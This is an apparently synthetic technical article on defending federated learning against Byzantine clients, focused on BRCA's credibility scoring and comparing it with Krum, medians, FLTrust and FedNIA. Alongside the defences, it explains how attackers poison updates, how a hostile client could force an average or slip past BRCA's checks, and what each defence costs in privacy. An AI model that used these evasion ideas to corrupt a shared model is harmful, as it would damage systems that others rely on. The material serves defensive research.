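# Credibility-weighted aggregation in federated learning: scoring clients and excluding those below the mean

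## Federated averaging and the clients that can break it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. The clients, such as phones, sensors or hospital computers, train copies of the model on their own data and send only the results to a server, which combines them into a new version. Because the server has no access to the training data, honest results are hard to distinguish from those sent by a broken device or by somebody trying to ruin the model. One family of defences gives each client's contribution a credibility score in every round, drops the clients that score worse than the round's average, and weights the rest by their scores. Zhai, Ren and colleagues (2021) proposed one such defence, BRCA, in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Credibility Assessment on Non-IID Data*.

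### One round of averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced together with the term "federated learning". A round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends each of them the current global model, a long vector of weights $w_t$.
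2. Client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and trains on its own $n_k$ examples. It splits them into small batches and, for each batch, moves the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss (the measure of error). It may go through its data several times.
3. The client sends its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$ to the server. In some systems it sends the change in weights instead; either one counts as a client update.
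4. The server averages the updates, and the next round starts from the result.

The average gives each client a weight in proportion to its dataset:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the participating clients hold. The clients are weighted in these proportions because averaging their local losses with these weights gives the loss on the pooled data, which the server would minimise if it had the data.

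The formula does not account for the quality of an update. McMahan and colleagues listed corrupted updates among the practical problems they did not address. Ten years later, *BRFID* (2026), a paper on intrusion detection, still describes plain FedAvg as assuming good faith and unable to filter out or discount a hostile update.

A small example shows how bad this is. Suppose the model has a single weight and three clients take part, with 500, 300 and 200 examples. Honest training gives them the values 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9, so the new global weight is

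$$0.5 \times 1.0 + 0.3 \times 1.2 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 1.04.$$

Now the third client, the smallest of the three, decides that the answer should be −10. The two honest clients contribute 0.86, so it needs $0.86 + 0.2x = -10$, and it sends $x = -54.3$. If it prefers 1,000, it sends 4,995.7. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version: for any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_i$, in any number of dimensions, one client can force the outcome $U$ by sending

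$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n} U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n} V_i .$$

An attacker can hit a target exactly only if it knows what every other client is sending, but it can wreck the model without that knowledge by sending any sufficiently large number. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that setting the attacker's weight to zero would solve the problem, but that the server must first identify the attacker.

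### Byzantine clients and the three standard attacks

A Byzantine client is one that sends arbitrary or harmful updates, through malice or malfunction. The word comes from distributed computing, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues. The 2018 paper lists crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable channels as causes of Byzantine behavior that involve no malice.

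Theorists tend to assume the worst case, in which such clients know the whole system, including the server's aggregation rule, and can collude. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, also let the set of faulty machines change from round to round. Theorists do limit the number of faulty clients, usually to fewer than half, because a server that sees only the updates cannot tell which answer is right if half the clients agree on one and half on another.

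Experiments need something more definite than "arbitrary". Zhai and colleagues test BRCA against three attacks that also appear in Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *RSA*, a paper on robust training with differing datasets. The names match, but the settings differ a good deal:

| Attack | What the Byzantine client sends | Zhai and colleagues | Li, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value | One constant in every coordinate | 5 | 100 |
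| Sign flipping | Its true update times a negative number | −5 | −4 |
| Gaussian noise | Normally distributed random numbers | Added to the true update, scale 0.3 | In place of the true update, scale 10,000 |

In the three-client example, a same-value attack with the constant 5 moves the average from 1.04 to 1.86. Sign flipping turns the third client's 0.9 into −4.5 and the average into −0.04, which nearly cancels the two honest clients' updates. Noise of scale 0.3 typically shifts the average by only about 0.06, but it does so independently in every coordinate, and even a modest image classifier has over a million coordinates. Surviving noise of scale 10,000 is therefore little evidence that a defence can handle noise of scale 0.3, which leaves most of the true update intact.

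All three attacks are untargeted, meaning they are meant to lower accuracy in general, and little is done to disguise them. The stealthiest common variant is probably the sign flip without magnification. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) uses this variant because the update keeps its normal length, so a simple limit on length doesn't catch it.

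### Why honest updates can look unusual

Outliers are harder to spot when honest clients don't send similar updates. Their updates would be roughly the same if each client held a random sample of the same data, but real client data is not IID (independent and identically distributed) in this way. The main difference that matters here is label skew, which means that clients hold different mixes of classes. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition app, where each phone holds mostly images of its owner's face.

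One client might have only pictures of cats, and another only pictures of trucks. Local training pushes the first client's copy of the model towards answering "cat" whatever the input, and pushes the same weights in the second client's copy in a different direction. Both clients follow the protocol correctly, but their updates are far from each other and from the average.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) quantify the effect in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*. They measure skew as the distance between a client's class proportions and those of the whole population, summing the absolute differences over the classes. With ten equally common classes, a client that holds just one class scores $0.9 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.8$. They prove an upper bound on how far the federated weights drift from those produced by centralised training. The bound grows with this distance, the learning rate and the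 number of local steps between averages. In runs without attackers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, FedAvg reached 81% accuracy at distance 0, 74% at 1.44 and 44% at 1.8.

A client's update may be far from the others because its data is unusual or because the client is an attacker, and distance alone doesn't tell the server which. This is less of a problem if attacks shift updates much more than skewed data does. Li, Cheng and colleagues compressed the updates with a neural network and found that the shift from skewed data was small compared with the shift from an attack. However, their illustrations use additive noise and sign flipping, and an attacker who shifts its update less will be closer to the honest clients. In *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025) still list two open problems for defences that look at one round at a time: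 honest clients with unusual data get flagged, and clever attackers imitate normal clients.

### Rules that look for a robust centre

The earliest defences replaced the average with another measure of the centre that a few extreme values can't shift far, and did not try to identify attackers.

Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, relies on honest updates lying close together. The server scores each of the $n$ updates by summing the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $f$ is the number of Byzantine clients to tolerate, and adopts only the update with the lowest score. The guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so protection against one attacker requires at least five clients.

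The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to all the updates, and it need not coincide with any of them. Chen, Su and Xu are usually cited for using it against Byzantine clients, under the label GeoMed. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) use a weighted version in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*. Corrupted clients can't move this weighted median arbitrarily far, whatever updates they send, as long as they hold less than half of the total weight.

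Yin and colleagues analysed the trimmed mean, in which the server sorts the clients' values for each coordinate, deletes the same fixed fraction from each end, and averages the rest.

When the third client sends −54.3, the weighted geometric median in the three-client example is 1.0. An unweighted trimmed mean that drops one value at each end also gives 1.0. Both are close to the 1.04 obtained when all three clients are honest.

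Krum scores every client, but only to choose one representative update. The server leaves the other $n-1$ unused without judging whether they are faulty. This is a problem only when honest updates aren't interchangeable. In an example from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, half of the clients hold the value +1 and the other half −1, with one client left over. The true mean is about 0, yet Krum and the medians all return +1 or −1. They also trained a digit classifier with 20 clients, no attackers, and some digits much rarer than others. When the clients' data differed, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. They report that the models trained with robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. Their remedy, bucketing, averages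 the updates in small random groups and then applies the robust rule to the group averages, which differ less from one another.

### Scoring clients, and the two ways to get it wrong

The other approach takes up the cure that Blanchard and colleagues mentioned in passing. The server works out a score $r_i \ge 0$ for each client $i$ and averages with the scores as weights:

$$w_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_i r_i\, w_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

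FedAvg is the special case $r_i = n_i$. Li, Cheng and colleagues keep the dataset sizes as weights but set the weight of every suspected client to zero, which is hard exclusion. BRCA replaces the dataset size with the credibility score. Sheikhi and colleagues add soft exclusion, in which an update's weight falls from 1 to 0 as its distance from the geometric median increases between two thresholds. The server then multiplies this weight by the client's reputation from earlier rounds.

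The proof that one client can force any average doesn't apply to these rules, because it requires weights that stay fixed whatever the client sends. A client that sends −54.3 risks getting zero weight. If the server drops it, the average of the other two clients is $0.86 / 0.8 = 1.075$. This differs slightly from the 1.04 that three honest clients would give, because the third client's 200 examples are also excluded.

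The server can make two kinds of error when it chooses which clients to drop. A false exclusion occurs when it drops an honest client's update, and the false exclusion rate is the share of honest clients it drops. A missed attacker is a Byzantine client whose update it keeps. For example, if a round has 24 honest and 6 Byzantine clients, and the server drops six honest clients and five Byzantine ones, the false exclusion rate is 25% and there is one missed attacker.

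When the scores of honest and Byzantine clients overlap, moving the cutoff to reduce one of the two errors tends to increase the other. Suppose five honest clients have anomaly scores (higher means more unusual) of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and two attackers have 6 and 20. A cutoff of 5 excludes both attackers but also the honest client at 8. A cutoff of 10 keeps every honest client but misses the attacker at 6. No cutoff classifies every client correctly, because one honest client scores higher than one attacker. Reducing both errors together requires a score that separates the two groups better.

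Karimireddy and colleagues constructed a case of total overlap. In their mimic attack, all the Byzantine clients copy one honest client's update. Any score that depends only on the update is the same for the copies and the original, so the server either keeps the attackers or excludes an honest client along with them. The attack works by over-representing one client's data. With 5 mimics among 25 clients and skewed data, accuracy fell to 37% under Krum but was still 93% under plain averaging.

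The harm from each error depends on the data and the attack. Under strong label skew, excluding an honest client may remove a whole class from the training data. In one experiment, Li, Xu and colleagues spread ten digits over 20 clients so that two clients held each digit. When four clients turned Byzantine, two digits disappeared from the honest data, and the best possible accuracy dropped to around 80%. If those four clients were honest and the server wrongly excluded them, accuracy would have the same limit. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) similarly criticizes even improved outlier filters for rejecting legitimate updates from clients with unusual data.

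Li, Cheng and colleagues argue that missed attackers matter less than they might seem to, because an attacker has to send a drastically different update to do real damage, and that makes it detectable. This seems right for a single round. The argument is weaker over many rounds, because some known attacks add a small, steady bias that is hard to detect in any one round but eventually makes training fail. *FedGuard* (2025) reports that malicious updates pass as benign at high rates under existing defences.

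The same tension exists for the robust-centre rules, and there it has a precise form. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, consider a rule built to withstand $\hat f$ Byzantine clients when there are really $f$ among $n$. If $\hat f$ is too small, the result can be arbitrarily bad. If it is large enough, the squared error that the rule can guarantee is at best

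$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

times the average squared spread of the honest updates. With 30 clients, 6 of them Byzantine, this factor is 1/3 for a rule built to withstand exactly 6 and 1 for a rule built to withstand 12. Since the factor multiplies the spread, caution is nearly free when honest clients agree and expensive under label skew.

Skew doesn't always make attackers harder to pick out, though. *TinyGuard* (2026) describes a detector with a threshold tuned to balance false alarms against missed attackers. In a sign-flipping test with 20% Byzantine clients, about one in five of the clients the detector flagged were honest, under both moderate skew (precision 0.80) and extreme skew (precision 0.81).

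## What a server can measure about one client's update

BRCA bases its credibility score on two measurements: how badly an autoencoder reproduces part of the update, and how well the client's model performs on a sample of that client's own data. Other defences compare the update with the round's other updates, or with one the server trains itself. Most of these measurements need something that a server running plain federated averaging doesn't have, such as examples of normal updates or data it can trust. Comparing the round's updates with one another needs only the updates, but is unreliable if attackers can distort the point of comparison.

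### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to output a copy of its input. The difficulty comes from a narrow layer in the middle. The first half of the network, the encoder, has to squeeze the input into a few numbers, and the second half, the decoder, has to rebuild the input from them. This works only for inputs with regularities that the network has learned. In the standard method, which *GCA* (2026) summarises, the autoencoder trains on normal data alone and the detector then scores a new input $x$ by its reconstruction error,

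$$s(x) = \|x - D(E(x))\|^2,$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder. The assumption is that unusual inputs come out badly.

Suppose a model has two weights, and every normal update changes the second by twice as much as the first, as in (1, 2) or (1.5, 3). A simple linear autoencoder can store such an update as a single number, its position along this line, and rebuild both values from it. For the slightly unusual update (1.1, 1.9), it returns the nearest point on the line, (0.98, 1.96), and the squared error is 0.018. For (2, −1), it returns (0, 0), and the squared error is 5. However, (10, 20) also lies on the line, so its error is zero although the update is far too large. Real autoencoders are nonlinear and usually reconstruct updates poorly when they are far outside the range of the training data, so they would probably flag (10, 20). But the error measures departure from a learned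 pattern, which is only a proxy for harm.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, applied this idea to client updates. Zhai and colleagues use the resulting detector as a baseline under the name Abnormal. To limit computation, the detector examines only 3,000 weights from each update, picked at random from the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. Convolutional layers detect local patterns in an image, and later layers use those patterns to classify it. The autoencoder's first layer has 64 units, so 3,000 inputs require 192,000 connections, while a million would require 64 million. In their 2020 paper, Li and colleagues again sample weights at random, and acknowledge that this may not give the best representation. *SecureFed* (2025) still describes the trade-off between compression, client privacy and model performance as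 a challenge.

BRCA's detector takes only the last convolutional layer as input, so it can't detect changes anywhere else. The CIFAR-10 classifier used by Zhai and colleagues also has three fully connected layers, and a client can alter those freely without affecting its reconstruction error. Their experiments don't test this case, because all three attacks change every weight. It is also unclear what the detector takes as input in their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the model is a logistic regression with no convolutional layer.

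### Where the normal examples come from

An autoencoder needs examples of normal updates before it can score anything. The 2019 version trains on weights the server has already collected, which works only if few of them came from attackers. In the 2020 version, Li and colleagues generate the examples by training the same kind of classifier centrally on the test portion of each dataset and saving its weights after every step. They use the saved weights to train a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a probability distribution and rebuilds it from a random draw. They assume that some public dataset is generally available, and argue that nobody could design the network's architecture without one.

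This setup is close to a best case because benchmark test data has the same classes and source as the clients' data, while a public dataset for a real task may differ in both. Zhai and colleagues object that a server usually has no such test set, that a small sample can't represent all the clients' data, and that the detector never changes once training starts.

BRCA's detector adapts instead:

1. Before federated training, the server pre-trains the autoencoder on a related task. For MNIST, this task uses 20,000 lowercase letters from the NIST handwriting collection. For CIFAR-10, it uses ten classes from the larger CIFAR-100 collection, such as lamp, lobster and forest, none of which appear in CIFAR-10.
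2. In each round, the server scores all the updates with the current autoencoder and combines the result with the own-data test described below.
3. It judges a client honest if its credibility is at least the mean of the round. From these clients it sets aside a fraction $d$ with the highest scores and the same fraction with the lowest.
4. It fine-tunes the autoencoder with one gradient step on the last convolutional layer of each remaining client.

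To compare the two detectors, Zhai and colleagues turned each detection score into a probability that the client is honest and measured its cross-entropy loss, which is high when a detector gives the wrong answer a high probability. On CIFAR-10 with two classes per client, BRCA's detector started with a higher loss than Abnormal because it had not been trained on the target task. Its loss fell over the rounds while Abnormal's rose, and it ended with the lower loss against all three attacks. The researchers also report that BRCA's detector improves as label skew increases. They don't explain why, and elsewhere they say skew makes it harder to tell attackers from honest clients.

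Step 3 is the weak point because the detector's own decisions determine what it trains on. If an attacker passes as honest, fine-tuning makes the autoencoder better at reproducing that attacker's weights, which lowers the attacker's error and helps it pass the next round. The server can also keep excluding an honest client with unusual data, because the autoencoder never trains on the excluded updates and they continue to look unusual. Setting aside the extreme scores gives some protection against an attacker that barely passed, but none against one with a middling score.

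The risk is greatest at the start, when the detector is least accurate and its choices determine what it learns first. In Zhai and colleagues' comparison, the feedback loop improved the detector. But only two of the ten clients were Byzantine, their attacks were crude, and the own-data test helped pick the training examples, so we can't tell from this result what happens when the first few selections are bad.

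A defence for mobile networks in *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025) has the same weakness in a simpler form. The server trains an autoencoder on client models it considers reliable, then uses it to check every client and excludes those whose error is above the mean. If the reliable set includes an attacker, the autoencoder is trained to treat that attacker's model as normal.

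Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, avoid both the test data and part of the feedback. Their server feeds 100 random noise images to the current global model and to every client's model, and records the average response of each neuron. It trains an autoencoder on the global model's responses and measures how badly this autoencoder reproduces each client's. The responses reflect how a change in weights affects the model's behaviour. If $\phi(W)$ stands for the expected responses of a model with weights $W$, then for a small change $\Delta W_i$ from the global weights $W_G$,

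$$\phi(W_G + \Delta W_i) - \phi(W_G) \approx J\,\Delta W_i,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the responses with respect to the weights. A large change that barely affects the responses counts for little, and a small one that affects them strongly counts for a lot. The autoencoder has a separate part for each layer, and the training loss gives all layers equal importance, so a small output layer doesn't get lost among larger ones.

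The global model is fixed before the round's updates arrive, so no client can influence the standard used to assess it in that round. Attackers that passed in earlier rounds can still influence that standard through the global model. Hallaji and colleagues argue that this effect stays small as long as most clients are honest, but their experiments don't test cases with more than 20% attackers. In their tests, the method also did well against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular pattern in the input sets off, even though random noise might be expected to miss them.

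An autoencoder is unlikely to catch an update that is almost identical to an honest one. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) describes attacks that add tiny amounts of noise to a normal update and still do damage, contrary to Li and colleagues' argument that only drastic changes matter. The proposed defence tries to remove the noise rather than exclude such updates. After other checks, it splits the remaining updates into two groups by reconstruction error and replaces those in the high-error group with the autoencoder's reconstructions.

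### Checking updates against trusted data

If the server has some data of its own, it can check an update more directly. The best-known example is FLTrust (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), in which the server collects a small, clean "root dataset" of 100 examples by default. Cao and colleagues argue that this is feasible, and mention that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create such data for next-word prediction.

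FLTrust doesn't measure the clients' loss on the root data. In each round the server trains on the root data just as a client would, which gives it a reference update $g_0$. Its trust score for client $i$ is the cosine of the angle between the client's update $g_i$ and the reference, with negative values set to zero:

$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right)$$

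The server then rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages the updates, weighted by trust score. An update here is the change in the model weights, because the direction of the weights themselves is a poor indicator of what a client learned in the round. Suppose the reference is (1, 0). A client that sends (3, 4) gets a score of 0.6, and the server rescales its update to (0.6, 0.8). Clients that send (−2, 0) or (0, 3) both get a score of zero, although the second may be an honest client whose data has nothing in common with the root data.

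Fang and colleagues earlier proposed measuring error or loss on such a dataset and removing the updates that made the global model worse. Cao and colleagues say this is ineffective in many cases, and Li and colleagues think it requires too much computation when there are many clients to test.

Trusted data is attractive because the defense can work even when most clients are malicious. Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the final model's error for any number of malicious clients, and in one set of experiments FLTrust withstood up to 90% malicious clients. The proof assumes that the root data and every client's data come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover label skew. It also assumes a strongly convex loss function, which neural networks don't have. The experiments include only fairly mild skew. In the usual setting, about half of a client's data comes from one class, and the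 rest is spread evenly over the other nine. This setting scores 0.8 on the measure of skew from Zhao and colleagues. The two most skewed settings in BRCA's experiments score 1.6, where each client has two classes, and 1.8, where each has one.

The root data also has to resemble the clients' data as a whole. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of it from a single class. The table gives the error rate of the final model when 20% of the clients are malicious and use an attack designed against Krum, and when nobody attacks:

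| Share of root data from one class | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| MNIST, Krum attack | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, Krum attack | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With ten classes, an error rate of 0.90 is no better than guessing. FLTrust works with a moderate bias but fails abruptly when the bias is larger. On CIFAR-10, this happens even without an attacker.

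Whether a server can get good root data depends on the application. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), getting it takes almost no extra work, because the provider had already trained the first stage of the model on clean data and could keep 1,000 of those images. Ebron, Zhang and Yang (2023), in *Identifying the Truth of Global Model*, call clean root data impractical for many applications. *FL-OA* (2026) criticizes an earlier scheme in which a third party holds the root data instead of the server, because this data still differs from the data on the devices and so pulls the reference update away from the honest ones. *FoggyTrust* (2026) raises the same problem with FLTrust, which may rate honest clients as untrustworthy when data is skewed across clients, only because their data differs from the root data.

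In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, Shrestha and Joshi (2026) have the server apply each update to the global model separately and record the change in accuracy on a common set of 1,000 held-out images. They argue that requiring every update to improve accuracy would be too strict, because an honest client with skewed data can temporarily make the model worse on the common set. The server therefore compares each change with the round's median change and rejects only clients far below it. This helps, but the screen still kept only 90.3% of honest updates under moderate label skew and 76.9% under severe skew. Some of the honest updates may have been rejected by the screen's second test, which checks an update's direction and length.

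### Testing each client on its own data

BRCA gives every client a different test. Before training starts, each client sends the server a small random sample of its own data. In each round the server calculates the loss of the client's model on that client's sample:

$$l_i = \frac{1}{|D_i^s|}\sum_{j} \ell\big(D_i^{s(j)}, w_i\big)$$

Here $D_i^s$ is client $i$'s shared data, $D_i^{s(j)}$ is the $j$-th example in it, $w_i$ is the client's model, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Zhai and colleagues reason that honest training should produce a model that does well on the client's own data, regardless of what data the other clients hold.

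A common test set can give a low score to an honest client whose data covers few classes. Suppose a client has only pictures of cats, and after local training its model gives "cat" a probability of 90% for any picture and divides the remaining 10% equally among nine other classes. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. On a common test set with ten equally frequent classes, the client's model has an average loss of 4.06, while a model that guesses at random, giving each class 10%, has a loss of 2.30. A server that used this test set would therefore score the random model higher, even though the client's model has a loss of only 0.11 on the client's own pictures, where random guessing still gives 2.30.

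The test is fair to clients with unusual data but may be unfair to those whose data is harder to learn. BRCA scores clients by comparing their losses, and a model that only has to recognise cats can quickly reach a very low loss, while one that has to distinguish all ten classes has a harder task. In each of Zhai and colleagues' settings, all clients hold the same number of classes, so their results don't show how much this matters. The shared samples can also be very small. Zhai and colleagues recommend a sharing rate of 1%, which is 50 images per client in their CIFAR-10 setup and would be six in their MNIST setup.

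A more serious objection is that a hostile client chooses the sample on which the server tests it. A client could share only pictures of cats and train normally, but then raise the output layer's score for "cat" so far that its model labels every image "cat". Its loss on its own sample would be almost zero, so it would look better than most honest clients. Its last convolutional layer would be exactly what honest training produced, so its reconstruction error would be normal too. Neither of BRCA's measurements would detect the attack, and since BRCA doesn't limit the size of an update, the exaggerated change could dominate the average. The sample wouldn't expose the client either, because under strong label skew honest clients also hold a single class. A client that trains on wrong labels can get a low loss without altering the output layer this way, by sharing examples with the same wrong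 labels, which its model will fit.

In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, the Byzantine clients train on genuine data, and the attack then alters the finished weights. The data these clients share stays genuine throughout, which is the situation in which the own-data test works best. The results are therefore informative about clients that malfunction, or that an attacker takes over after they have shared their data, but tell us little about clients that are hostile from the beginning.

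A false sample can do further damage at the end of each round. BRCA then runs a "unified update", in which the server trains the averaged model on the data shared by all the clients it judged honest. If one of those clients is an attacker that shared mislabelled examples, the server trains on them. FLTrust would also fail if its root data were poisoned, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, but FLTrust's provider collects that data and can check it. Zhai and colleagues leave the security of BRCA's shared data to future work.

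A different design keeps the data on the client. *Robust Federated Anomaly Detection Using Dual-Signal Autoencoders* (2025) describes a system for kidney-stone images in which the shared model is an autoencoder. Each client measures the current model's reconstruction error on its local images, which shows whether they are corrupted. The server combines this error with the distance between the client's new weights and the global ones. This may be good enough for hospitals with faulty cameras, but a hostile client could report a low error.

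### Similarity to the other updates

A server with neither trusted data nor a trained detector can compare the updates with one another. It usually calculates a reference from all the updates and scores each one by its distance or angle from that reference. This works only if bad updates have not distorted the reference.

Suppose five clients send changes to a single weight. Four are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and one attacker sends −10. The mean is −1.16. If the server scores clients by whether their changes have the same sign as the mean, the attacker gets a perfect score and all four honest clients get the worst possible one. If the server uses the median, 1.0, instead, the scores are reversed.

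This is why recent methods start from a robust centre. Shrestha and Joshi use the median of each coordinate. If $c$ is the cosine between a client's update and this median update, and $r$ is the length of the client's update divided by the median length, their quality score is

$$D = \frac{1+c}{2}\, e^{-\max(0,\ r-1.5)}$$

An update that points in the same direction as the median and has a normal length scores 1. One at right angles to the median scores 0.5, just below the minimum of 0.55. Two honest clients with no classes in common can easily send nearly perpendicular updates, so the rule can reject a client merely for having rare data.

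Ebron and colleagues calculate the reference and the weights together in a method called FedTruth. It looks for a global update $\Delta^*$ and client weights $p_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_k g(p_k)\, d(\Delta^*, \Delta_k) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_k p_k = 1,$$

where $d$ is a distance and $g$ is a non-negative function of the weight. Clients close to the estimated global update get more weight, which moves the estimate towards them. FedTruth needs no root data, and it is meant to preserve the contributions of clients with rare data. But its weights depend on distance, and Ebron and colleagues themselves note that outliers are ambiguous when the server has no data to check them against.

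They also assume that attackers never make up more than half of the clients selected in a round. Having a minority of attackers among all clients doesn't guarantee this, because the proportion varies from round to round. In Shrestha and Joshi's experiments, 10 of the 50 clients are attackers and the server selects 10 clients at random each round. The chance that at least five of those ten are attackers is about 1.8%, so it should happen about twice in 100 rounds. In such a round, even the median may be closer to the attackers' updates.

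Some methods instead treat high similarity between updates as suspicious. FoolsGold looks for groups of clients whose contributions are too similar, since one attacker may be running many fake clients. Hallaji and colleagues report that it identifies such groups well when they exist but tends to flag honest participants by mistake. It is hard to say in general how similar two honest updates should be, because that depends on how similar the clients' data is.

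### The privacy cost of scoring

To make any of these measurements, the server has to read each client's update separately. This creates a privacy risk because an update contains information about the data used to compute it. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) lists three known attacks on readable updates: gradient inversion, which reconstructs training examples; membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data; and property inference, which reveals general facts about the data.

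The standard remedy, secure aggregation, lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else. In a common version every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Say three clients have the values 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9. The first and second agree on 40, the first and third on −7, and the second and third on 15. They send

$$1.0 + 40 - 7 = 34, \qquad 1.2 - 40 + 15 = -23.8, \qquad 0.9 + 7 - 15 = -7.1.$$

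The masks cancel in the sum, which is the correct 3.1. But the server learns nothing useful from the individual numbers, and if the third client's true value were −54.3, it could detect the problem only from the sum. *CQSA* (2026) notes that hiding individual updates protects privacy but limits the server's ability to detect Byzantine behaviour.

BRCA needs raw data from every client as well as readable updates. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and performance, and note that only the server sees the shared data. But federated learning exists largely to keep raw data away from the server. In their example of a face-recognition app, even a 1% sample would consist of photographs of the user's face. FLTrust and FedNIA need no client data. Hallaji and colleagues argue that responses to random noise are unlikely to reveal anything sensitive, though their server still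 receives each client's full model, and they assume the server is trustworthy.

In 2019 Li and colleagues said that their detector would also work when the server can't read updates directly because they are masked, have added noise, or are processed inside a trusted execution environment (a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't inspect). However, their paper covers only unencrypted updates. The trusted execution environment seems the most straightforward of the three options, because the detector inside it would see ordinary updates.

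In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (Rahmati and Rahmati, 2026), clients add random noise to their updates and then mask them, and the server scores each client by its similarity to a trimmed mean. Both the trimmed mean and the similarity scores require each client's unmasked values, but the server receives only masked updates and recovers only their sum. The paper doesn't explain where the individual values come from.

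The noise would be a problem even without the masks. At the paper's privacy setting, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation about 2.4 times the maximum length of the whole update. In a model with 10,000 weights, the total noise is then roughly 240 times that maximum length, so a similarity score for the noisy update would be almost entirely random. This is hard to reconcile with the robustness the paper reports.

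*PRoVeFL* (2026) takes a more promising route with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on numbers while they stay encrypted. Its servers can add, subtract and take weighted averages of masked, encrypted updates and calculate their lengths. They can also verify the results before using them. These operations are enough for many defences based on length or distance. However, the weights may be public, and a public credibility score would reveal which clients have unusual data.

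BRCA would be much harder to adapt to encrypted updates, because its server would have to run an autoencoder and a full classifier on encrypted weights, and the nonlinear steps in neural networks take a lot of computation under encryption. Clients would also still have to share some of their images, which the server uses both to test their models and to train the global one.

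## How BRCA turns two scores into one weight

For each client, BRCA's server has the reconstruction error of the client's update and the loss of the client's model on the server's shared data. The server must combine these two numbers, which are in different units, into one weight. Zhai and colleagues' conversion resembles an earlier formula that Li and colleagues proposed in 2019 for reconstruction errors alone.

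### The 2019 credit score

The 2019 formula keeps the dataset sizes from federated averaging and adds a penalty for unusual updates. Each client first gets an anomaly score

$$A_k = \frac{1+\mathrm{Err}_k}{1+\min_j \mathrm{Err}_j},$$

where $\mathrm{Err}_k$ is the client's reconstruction error. The most normal client in the round scores 1 and the others score more. The server then weights each client by its credit score,

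$$c_k = \frac{n_k\, A_k^{-L}}{\sum_j n_j\, A_j^{-L}}.$$

A larger $L$ penalizes high anomaly scores more harshly. Li and colleagues use $L=2$, so doubling a client's anomaly score divides its term in the numerator by four. They recommend a larger $L$ if one client owns much of the data, presumably because that client would otherwise keep a lot of weight even with a high anomaly score.

Suppose the same three clients, with 500, 300 and 200 examples, have reconstruction errors of 0.5, 0.8 and 5. Their anomaly scores are 1, 1.2 and 4, and their credit scores are 0.694, 0.289 and 0.017. The third client has lost more than 90% of its original weight of 0.2, but if it sends −54.3, the new global weight is still only 0.10, compared with 1.04 if all three clients were honest. Raising $L$ to 4 brings the result back to 0.98, but it also reduces the weight of the second client, which is honest, to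 0.22 from its original 0.30.

Li and colleagues argue that training with credit scores converges whenever federated averaging does, because the scores sum to 1. This doesn't follow when there are attackers, because a single huge update can still ruin a weighted average.

BRCA also has a version with hard exclusion. The server sets a client's credit score to zero if its anomaly score is above a threshold, such as the mean or median of the round, and to $n_k/n$ otherwise. In the paper's experiments, a cut at the mean gave almost the same accuracy as federated averaging without attackers. Under the formula as printed, the remaining weights no longer sum to 1, so an implementation has to rescale them. Without rescaling, dropping the third client would give 0.86 instead of 1.075.

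The formula also depends on the scale of the errors. If all three errors in the example were a hundred times smaller, they would be much smaller than the 1 in the numerator and denominator. The third client's anomaly score would be 1.04 and its weight 0.187, close to its weight under plain federated averaging, although its error would still be ten times the first client's.

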